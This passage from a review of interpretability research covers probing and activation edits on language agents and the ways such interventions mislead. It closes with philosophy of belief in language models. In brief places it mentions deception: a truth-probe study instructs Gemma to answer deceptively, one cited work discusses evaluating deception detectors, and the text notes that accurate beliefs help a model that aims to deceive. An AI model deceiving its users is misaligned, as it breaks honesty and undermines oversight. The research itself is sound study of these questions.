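They had much less success editing activations. They edited the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, either by steering towards a move or by copying in activations from a point where the agent preferred a different move. The table shows how often the agent chose the intended move.

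| Change | Intended move (%) |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, when the original move had a probability below 0.7 | 100 |
| Added sentence, when the original move had a probability of at least 0.95 | 62.5 |
| Steering towards a move | 3.6 |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6 |
| Replacing a small subspace | 0 |
| Replacing all activations in the window, at the best layer | 20.8 |

Neither intervention tested whether the agent uses information about the grid, so this result does not show that the agent uses states in its text but not states in its activations. The sentence named a move and called it correct, so the agent could follow it without using any information about the grid. Okcu and colleagues chose the window for the activation edits because they could decode from it how strongly the agent favoured one move over the others. They did not steer the agent's representation of its location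 or of whether it had the key.

Decisiveness is different from the choice of move, since an agent can be equally sure about going left or right. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the activations of 12 tokens, the model could still attend to all the earlier reasoning. They conclude only that their edits did not reliably control the move.

Another of their experiments comes closer to changing the state in the text. They combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that fitted the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. This was true even when they transplanted only the first 10% of the reasoning. The agent usually hasn't considered a particular move by that point, so the transplanted text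 may have influenced the model through its description of the other grid. But in ordinary reasoning, the agent gives its eventual move a probability of only about 0.35 at the same point, so the transplanted examples may not have been typical.

Instructions in the prompt can have a similarly strong effect. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models a description of an event and asked them to choose one of six actions. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max always chose the expected action when the prompt contained the information that decided it, even without the rest of the description. When Jia replaced that information with information from another event, GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong information 95.8% of the time. But the decisive information included a code for the action itself, so the models again had little need to infer the action from a state.

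### Beliefs about hidden information

In the grid worlds, the prompt shows the agent everything it needs to know. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied games in which the agent has to infer part of the state. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of game:

- In the matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, over several rounds, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know.
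- In a simplified form of poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on who has the highest.
- In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the agent acts, then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the agent's answers when asked for the same information. The probes were more accurate for the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium strategies of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The agent's answers were more accurate only for the secret word, which the researchers decoded without a trained probe, by comparing the activations with the model's vectors for the possible words.

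This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many games with known answers, while the models answered without such training. For Llama, Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the inference themselves by training a linear predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves. It estimated the opponent's strategy, which is close to how often the opponent has chosen A so far, almost as well as the probe did. But it was no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, where the probe did well. So the activations must contain some results that the model computed, though the evidence is much weaker for the opponent's strategy.

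A model may also choose well without representing the hidden state in a decodable form. In another set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types. Probes were least accurate at identifying the type when the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type. Yet with this prompt Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, both more often than when the prompt also stated how each type plays. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and payoffs, without first inferring the type.

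### Steering towards a belief about another player

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded beliefs affect the agent's choices by adding the probes' directions to the activations. In the matrix games, they steered the agent towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, and in poker, they steered it towards the belief that an opponent had a higher card. They tried five steering strengths on 50 games and used the best in the main test.

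The researchers ran the model on a matching game in which the steered belief was true, and recorded how likely it was to choose each action. They then checked whether steering in the original game moved the model's action probabilities closer to the recorded ones. Using those probabilities as the target, rather than a particular action, is a sensible way to take the goal into account, because a strong card should make the agent more cautious in some positions and make no difference in others.

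In the matrix games, steering brought the probabilities closer to the target about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance. It was also at chance in The Chameleon, but the steering direction there came from the readout that had already worked poorly for the secret word.

Sobotka and colleagues see this as evidence that the beliefs have a real but weak influence on actions. But they don't describe a control with random directions, and 50% may be too low a baseline. For example, if a model is almost certain to choose A, any disturbance that makes it less certain will bring it closer to a target in which A is less likely.

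Weak steering could also mean that the probe's direction is only part of what the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues address this by defining a belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can read at the point where the agent chooses its action. A belief-action gap then exists whenever the agent fails to make good use of that estimate, even if its choice depends on some other representation. The gap is therefore a stronger claim about the information available to the model than about how the model decides.

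### What the decoded beliefs would have earned

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated how many points the agents would have won by acting on their decoded beliefs. In the matrix games, they found the action with the highest expected payoff against the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy. Choosing that action would have done better than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choices, and acting on its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

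These figures show that the models could have played much better with the information they had, but are weaker evidence that the models failed to use beliefs about the opponent. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, as they seem to be here, one action is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. The example in the paper's prompt is such a game, because B earns the agent 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. B is the right choice whatever the agent believes about the opponent, so an agent that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs. The simple predictor's success also suggests that counting the opponent's past moves would bring much of the same benefit as decoding a belief.

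Part of the problem is a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The bias stayed with the letter A after the researchers switched the labels. This bias affects the choice of action, so the model can err even when its information about the opponent is correct.

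Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices substantially and weakened Llama's letter preference. But the models did not consistently earn more points, so a model can respond strongly to a stated belief without using it well. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did much better. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

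### Text adventure games

No published experiment seems to have edited the activations of an agent playing TextWorld, or the similar household tasks in ALFWorld, to test whether the agent uses the represented state. One of the two datasets that Li, Cao and Cheung used came from TextWorld, but they only probed the models. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a test that adds a model's prediction of the game state, as text, to an agent's prompt and measures the probability the agent assigns to an expert's next command.

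An experiment on the locked door could use two games in which the agent has the key and needs to go through the door. The door is locked in the first game and closed but unlocked in the second, so the best command is to unlock it in the first and open it in the second. Researchers could patch the represented state of the door from one game into the other and ask for a command immediately, before the agent can describe the door in its reasoning. If the agent then tried to open the locked door, and its answers about other objects stayed the same, that would be evidence that its representation of the lock affects its actions.

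## When an intervention gives the wrong verdict

An intervention can make an unused state look used (a false positive) or miss a state that the model does use (a false negative). Suppose researchers patch "unlocked" into the agent's activations in the locked-door game, and the agent tries to open the door. The agent might normally use that part of the activation to choose its moves, or the patch might have activated a route to the output that the model never otherwise uses. If the patch doesn't change the agent's behavior, the agent might ignore the lock, or it might read the lock's state from somewhere else.

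### A patch that creates its own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a false positive that can arise from patching along a single direction. In such cases, the direction combines one that carries the property but doesn't affect the output with another that can change the output but is normally inactive.

Take a base prompt whose answer is "jar", a source prompt whose answer is "watch", and an activation of only two numbers, (x, y). The value of x is −1 if Box 1 contains the jar and 1 if it contains the watch, but later layers ignore x. The value of y is 0 in both runs, but later layers would respond if it changed. The model actually gets its answer by another route, which contributes −4 to the logit difference in the base run and 4 in the source run:

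`logit difference = other route + 8y`

The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Now patch along the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (1, 1)/√2:

`h_new = (−1, 0) + [(2, 0) · v] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)`

| What the patch replaces | New activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −4 |
| x only | (1, 0) | −4 |
| y only | (−1, 0) | −4 |
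| The whole activation | (1, 0) | −4 |
| The part along v | (0, 1) | 4 |

Patching along v gives a recovered effect of 1, although the model does not use this activation to produce its normal answer. The difference in x determines the size of the edit, and the change in y affects the output. Replacing the whole activation has no effect, which shows that the result of patching along v is misleading.

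Real models can contain many such directions. Each transformer layer has an MLP, which expands the vector at a token, transforms it, and compresses it before adding the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded vector cannot affect the MLP's output, but they can still carry information that a patch can copy.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names in sentences like Zhang and Nanda's, where John gives something away and the right answer is "Mary". They measured the percentage of the right name's logit lead over the wrong name that a patch removed. At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead on average.

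| Place | Learned direction (%) | Without the part that later components ignore (%) | Whole activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the ignored part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the ignored part is the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three attention heads that copy the name, and all three patches worked.

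### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will usually extend partly into directions that later components ignore, because nothing in training prevents it. An ignored part in a learned direction would then be a normal property of the network.

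Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues built. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so patching it should count as faithful. With x = 1 and a source input of 5, the patch gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculated that removing the part of the patched direction that the output ignores reduces the output to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject a faithful patch.

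That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction. Subspace patching normally uses directions of length one, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction in the same network then also gives 5, so the example is too small for the test to distinguish the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. A large relative change in logits can mean little, since lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves its lead. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial shifts still matter because several components often contribute to the same signal.

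The two groups largely agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues also found that patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 worked about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for a direction in the MLP. The groups disagree about what the MLP direction means. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out, so that patching the whole activation would miss them. They think this is unlikely, partly because they could find similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That seems a good reason to distrust a direction that works only in an MLP, but it doesn't show whether any particular direction is misleading.

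### Joining two unrelated directions

The same kind of false positive can occur without a direction that the model ignores. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a learned edit can connect any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that steers the output. They trained an edit in Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Under this invented rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet the edit had strong effects in many layers.

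The same thing happened with a plausible rule as with the absurd one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and Llama-3.1-8B might do something similar. Sutter and colleagues learned an edit that appeared to switch this carry on or off, for example changing the answer from 91 to 81. Yet erasing the two dimensions it changed reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Later layers could have compensated for the erasure, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions.

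They also moved activations to points throughout those two dimensions and recorded the output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, sums with and without a carry both lay in a neutral region, and the edit had to push them out of it to change the answer. Researchers can check a state edit the same way. If the model uses the direction, prompts in which the watch is in Box 1 should already lie where the edit moves the other prompts.

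The edits in both tasks used a linear map slightly more flexible than the rotation in ordinary distributed alignment search. Rotations alone had some effect but did not work consistently. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also join unrelated directions, though under stricter conditions.

### Activations that never occur normally

In the worked example, the patched activation (0, 1) is unlike any the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push activations outside their normal range. Strong steering can do this, since some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. A patch that uses only values from real runs can also do it if it combines values that never occur together. The paper distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect the later computation,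 from pernicious ones, which produce the expected answer through a computation the model doesn't normally use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether the harmful edits are the ones furthest from normal activations. They planted hidden pathways in four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual activations. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful edits had depended on them.

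On sentences that called for "he" or "she", edits that succeeded through a planted pathway left activations, if anything, closer to normal than genuine successes did. Distributed alignment search was especially good at finding these pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, when the method learned its direction with the pathway in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on these sentences came mainly through that pathway.

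A test on later parts of the model worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision remained. This detected most of the harmful edits but missed those where a pathway kept each neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits failed this test. That is reassuring about common methods, but the test also detected at most 2.6% of harmful edits that used unusual combinations. There was a possible exception in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the search's remaining successes on verb agreement looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred it from using the direction it would normally find and the main directions of variation.

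### Forcing a word instead of changing a state

A strong edit can also make a model produce a word without changing any represented state. In the late layers, adding a large enough vector in the direction that raises the logit of "watch" will make the model output "watch" whatever the boxes contain.

Wu and colleagues object to an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, so that a patch could change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". A causal model that just returns the source prompt's answer would fit this result equally well. To rule that out, researchers need to learn the direction from many examples and test it on new ones.

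For an entity state, they can also ask other questions whose answers depend on it. Suppose an edit should move the watch from Box 1 to Box 2, and the question comes after the edited tokens:

| Question | If the state changed | If the edit only promotes "watch" |
|---|---|---|
| What does Box 2 contain? | The watch | The watch |
| What does Box 1 contain? | No longer the watch | Still the watch |
| Which box contains the watch? | Box 2 | Still Box 1 |
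| Anna wants to know the time. Which box should she open? | Box 2 | Still Box 1 |

Only the last three questions distinguish between the explanations. The Othello edits passed a demanding version of this test, because changing one disc also changed which moves the model treated as legal elsewhere on the board. Shih and colleagues' edit passed another version, since changing the next move changed the result to match. Edits to facts have done less well. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which changing one fact often failed to change others that logically depend on it.

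An edit that fails the test may still have done more than force a word. CodeLlama seems to work out a box's contents only after the question names the box, so there may be no shared state for one edit to change. An edit to a pointer at the last token can affect only the answer that follows, even if the model uses the pointer.

### Alignment maps that do the work

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to pick out the part of an activation to replace, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. In general, the alignment map φ can be any function that converts an activation into new coordinates and can be reversed:

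`h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))`

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map φ, almost any causal model fits any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations, and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible answer. The map can then identify the two inputs from their activations, compute the causal model's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. This means the map itself does the computation, much as a powerful probe can track a story even when the language model hasn't.

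Interchange interventions can also succeed in practice on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, using a causal model with a variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

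Restricting the map to linear functions can help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy followed the Pythia model's own progress more closely, although it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. The restriction may exclude few real representations, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet found a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. Among small models, Othello-GPT seemed to have one until Nanda and colleagues found a linear version. But linear maps can also find variables the model doesn't use, as the invented rule about gender and verbs shows.

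Another restriction is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map did poorly, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a causal model agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not show where the network represents each variable. For claims about location, it helps to use a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

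### Copies, compensation and distributed information

False negatives often arise because a model has other copies of a state or other ways to retrieve it. Editing all the known copies together helps only if researchers have found every copy.

Later layers can also compensate for an edit. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this affects even the test that limits later neurons, because the limits can themselves trigger compensation.

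An intervention can also miss information that is spread across more components than it edits. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in individual attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2. Intervening on any single head gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 0%, even for the two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible. Intervening on those two together gave less than 20%, and intervening on the combined output of all the heads gave about 48%. Testing the heads one by one would have suggested that none of them carried the information.

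Some of the signal was also spread across layers. Patching a direction in the residual stream worked about 11% of the time just before layer 8 and 69% just after it, so earlier layers had already supplied a little of the signal. Edits to a single layer can therefore look weak, which is one possible reason single-layer patches failed in the grid worlds.

### Editing in the wrong place

Even a well-designed edit will fail if the model doesn't read the state at that token and layer. Erasing the signal for a removed object worked at the object's name but not at the box's label. In chess, the layers where probes were most accurate were not the best ones to edit. A sensible response is to locate the information with patching and then edit it there.

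Research on factual knowledge shows why this may not work. Meng and colleagues had used a form of activation patching in 2022 to locate facts in a language model, and introduced an editing method called ROME. It changes the matrix *W* that compresses the expanded vector in one MLP:

`W_new = W + abᵀ`

The vector *b* responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and *a* is the change to the MLP's output that produces the new answer. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits could succeed even in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. The best layer for changing an answer was therefore not necessarily the one that stored the fact.

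Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL is close to an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activation, especially in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the intervention almost completely stopped working. ROME could therefore succeed by creating a new route to the answer, whether or not the layer stores the fact. That is fine for changing the model's answer, but it makes successful edits poor evidence of where a state is stored.

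### Directions that only the probe reads

A probe's direction can combine features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. If the direction consists mostly of unused features, an edit along it may have little effect even though the model uses the property the probe decodes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for whether a statement is true. The statements were about general facts, such as which country a city is in, rather than the state of an entity in a text. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly small changes to them affected the choice between "True"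 and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

The study removed three sets of features and measured how often the answer flipped. The main test removed 16 to 54 shared features, and two further tests removed 23 and 28 features.

| Features removed | Main test (%) | Average over five samples (%) | New statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both lists | 13.0–26.9 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
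| High on the probe's list only | 6.1 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 27% figure comes from the largest shared set in the main test, and the gap was smaller in the further tests. The shared features also had an advantage, since Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative. Removing them changed the probe's readout about five times as much as removing the shared features did, so the probe depended on the probe-only features much more than the model's answer did.

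Among 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. These changes did not make the model more truthful. The features therefore influence the answer, but the pattern could equally come from a general push towards "False" or from a change in what the model represents as true. Questions that depend on the fact without asking for "True" or "False" would help distinguish these explanations.

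### When training changes the readout

Post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, can change whether the model uses a property it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. When the models judged the truth of statements containing a negation, probes were at or near perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, but post-training corrected those answers.

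Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made them less sensitive to the difference on average. The direction of the change also depended on the training data. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material but reversed them on chat messages.

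To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between training checkpoints of the same model. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at tokens after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change in the answers, but swapping the text's own activations did not. In earlier layers, the text's activations also mattered in some models.

These judgments are not entity states, but the same could happen with an entity state such as the contents of a box. Editing the model's representation of "the watch is in Box 1" might have no effect on a base model's answer but change the answer after post-training, even if a probe decodes the state equally well from both models.

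## From used information to belief

An observer might explain an agent's attempt to open a locked door by saying that the agent believed the door was unlocked. If the only evidence for such a belief is a probe, there is a short argument against relying on it:

1. Beliefs guide what an agent says and does.
2. A successful probe shows that activations carry information. It doesn't show that the information guides anything.
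3. So a successful probe doesn't establish that the agent has a belief.

Most philosophers accept some version of premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says that a belief typically causes people to assert it when they speak sincerely and to form intentions that fit it, given their other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella if they want to stay dry and believe an umbrella will keep them dry. Someone who likes getting wet may also believe it will rain but leave the umbrella at home.

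Premise 2 follows from how probes work. In CodeLlama, for example, a probe could decode the removal signal at the box's label, but the model seemed not to use it. Things without beliefs also carry information. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a dictionary and of tracks in the snow. The tracks carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow doesn't know anything about it.

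### Why use is not enough

Interventions can supply the missing evidence that a state influences behaviour, but many things besides beliefs influence behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that machine-learning researchers call almost any state between a network's input and output a representation. Yetman proposes a stricter condition that requires the system to use the state in a way that depends on its content. Navigating with a map of Toronto meets this condition, but soaking up spilled milk with the map does not.

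A state can guide behaviour through its content without being a belief. An agent's goal of getting through a door guides behaviour this way, and so does a supposition. For example, an agent can plan for the door being locked without believing that it is.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that its standard of correctness sets belief apart. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. Training on text alone shapes a model's internal states to predict text, so a state that helps with prediction serves its purpose even if it is false. On this argument, such a model could represent the world accurately and still have no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers could change this, because the purpose of the states would then include truthfulness.

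Intervening on activations can't settle this, because the argument is about what training selected the states for, not what they do now. The argument also seems to rule out human beliefs. Replying to a related argument, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that humans came to track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproductive success. If beliefs can arise from selection for reproduction, it isn't clear why they couldn't arise from selection for prediction.

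### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation in a language model is belief-like. They are interested in how a model marks claims in general as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence. A representation can meet each standard more or less fully. The table applies the standards to the claim "the door is locked".

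| Standard | What it requires | Test with the door |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It is "locked" after Anna locks the door and "unlocked" after she unlocks it |
| Coherence | Decoded states fit together and survive rewording | If "the door is locked" comes out true, "the door is not locked" comes out false |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | The method also works for "Box 1 contains the watch" |
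| Use | The model uses the state in the way it would use a belief | After an edit to "unlocked", an agent that wants to go through tries the handle instead of fetching the key |

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model does well. But accuracy alone is a weak test, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that classified statements of common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A door probe could fail in the same way if it had only learned to detect the word "locked".

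A coherence test would expose that failure, and researchers can run it without knowing the right answers. It also covers combinations, so "the door is locked and the key is in the drawer" should be labeled true only if both parts are. However, coherence alone can't identify belief either. For example, whether most people believe a statement might be about as coherent a property as whether it is true.

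Most probes for entity states do poorly on uniformity by design. A direction for "my pawn on c2" applies to one piece on one square, and can't be used to decode the state of a door. The propositional probes built on binding vectors come closer, since they use the same matching method for countries, occupations and foods. But uniformity matters less than the other standards for deciding whether the model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons, because a uniform representation lets researchers decode beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way.

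Use is the standard that interventions test most directly. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. But the behavior we should predict depends on the model's goal. Having more true beliefs helps a model whether it is trying to tell the truth or to deceive, but the two goals lead to opposite answers.

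### Errors that a wrong state explains

An agent can also believe something false, and a false belief should lead to a matching mistake. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds this into three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
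- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding measures information as the reduction in uncertainty about the property *Z* that comes from knowing the activation *h*:

`I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − probe's average loss`

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the doors in a game are locked, *H(Z)* is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new examples then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a door is locked.

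Information in this sense is a property of activations across many inputs, so a single activation can still be wrong. Some theories, including the philosopher Fred Dretske's, use a stricter notion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on Dretske's view, a state carries the information that a door is locked only if the door is locked. If a state always had to carry that information to represent the door as locked, no state could represent an unlocked door as locked.

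Harding tests use and misrepresentation with two kinds of edit. Both should leave what probes decode about other properties nearly unchanged.

| Edit | What it does | Result that counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Makes the property less certain for every plausible probe | The output gets worse, so the system used the information |
| Correct | Moves what every plausible probe decodes towards the truth | The output improves, so the activation had misrepresented the property |

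Suppose the agent tries the handle of a locked door, and the decoded state is "unlocked". Researchers then change only that state, to "locked". If the agent now goes to fetch the key, the incorrect state explains why it tried the handle. Correcting the state with a patch from another run is riskier, because that run may have represented its own door incorrectly.

Few experiments on entity states have included this test. In the grid worlds, many of the agent's wrong moves fit the decoded map, but the researchers did not correct the map to see whether the moves improved. REMEDI improved GPT-J's answers about people's occupations, but its training rewarded any edit with that effect, so it may have compensated for an error elsewhere. Wrong states can't explain every mistake. When Qwen answered with a user's old preference, a probe at the answer position still favoured the current one.

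Yetman does not think the capacity to misrepresent should be a criterion for representation, because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A driver whose map is correct only for the highways does fine on the highways, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down gets lost. This is a good objection to defining representation by the capacity to misrepresent, but a weaker one to the correction test, which checks whether a particular wrong state caused a particular mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the criterion as redundant for their purposes, since anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

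### Belief without an inner representation

So far we have assumed that a belief is a representation inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of this view, called representationalism, but there are two well-known alternatives.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. In Schwitzgebel's (2022) example from *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, a person believes there is beer in the fridge if they go there when they want one, say "yes" when asked, and are surprised to find none. On this view, what goes on inside them to produce this pattern doesn't matter. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel's version fails.

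Interpretationists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to the system helps to predict its behaviour. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents have beliefs and desires under all viable interpretationist theories, and under all viable dispositionalist theories that leave conscious experience out of the definition of these states.

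Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea without looking at activations. They gave models cases in which something was unknown, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds. They then assumed that one number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision:

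`log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z`

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p/(1 − p)*. Each question has its own *α* and *β*, which are the same for every case. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's stated probabilities to predict the model's decisions, and also estimated it from the decisions to predict the stated probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

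This is good evidence that attributing a degree of belief helps to predict what capable models do in these settings, but it doesn't show what inside a model produces the pattern. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. This is a further difficulty for interpretationists.

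If either alternative to representationalism is right, a failed intervention doesn't show that a belief is absent. An agent could behave in every way as though the door were locked even if researchers never found a single state responsible. The argument against relying on probes still holds, because on these views belief depends on behaviour, and a decoded state that makes no difference to behaviour isn't a belief. Interventions are also still useful in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations, but argue that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people and far better access to their internal states. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the claim about behavioural evidence.

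### Beliefs that are not in use

People believe many things that aren't affecting them at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and call it occurrent when it comes to mind. An agent on its way to the garden might believe that the study door is locked, even though changing its representation of the door wouldn't affect its next step.

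The test therefore has to cover what the agent would do if the door became relevant. After making the edit, researchers can ask about the door or give the agent a reason to enter the study. If the edit still has no effect, the reason can't be that the door was irrelevant to what the agent was doing.

Some language models, such as CodeLlama in the boxes task, may not work out a state until they need it. A dispositionalist could still say that the model believed all along that the watch was in Box 1, since it would have answered correctly. A representationalist would probably ask whether the model had stored that content earlier, and not just the separate sentences from which it worked out the answer. The difference matters a great deal for editing the belief, though little for predicting what the model will do.

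### Saying and doing

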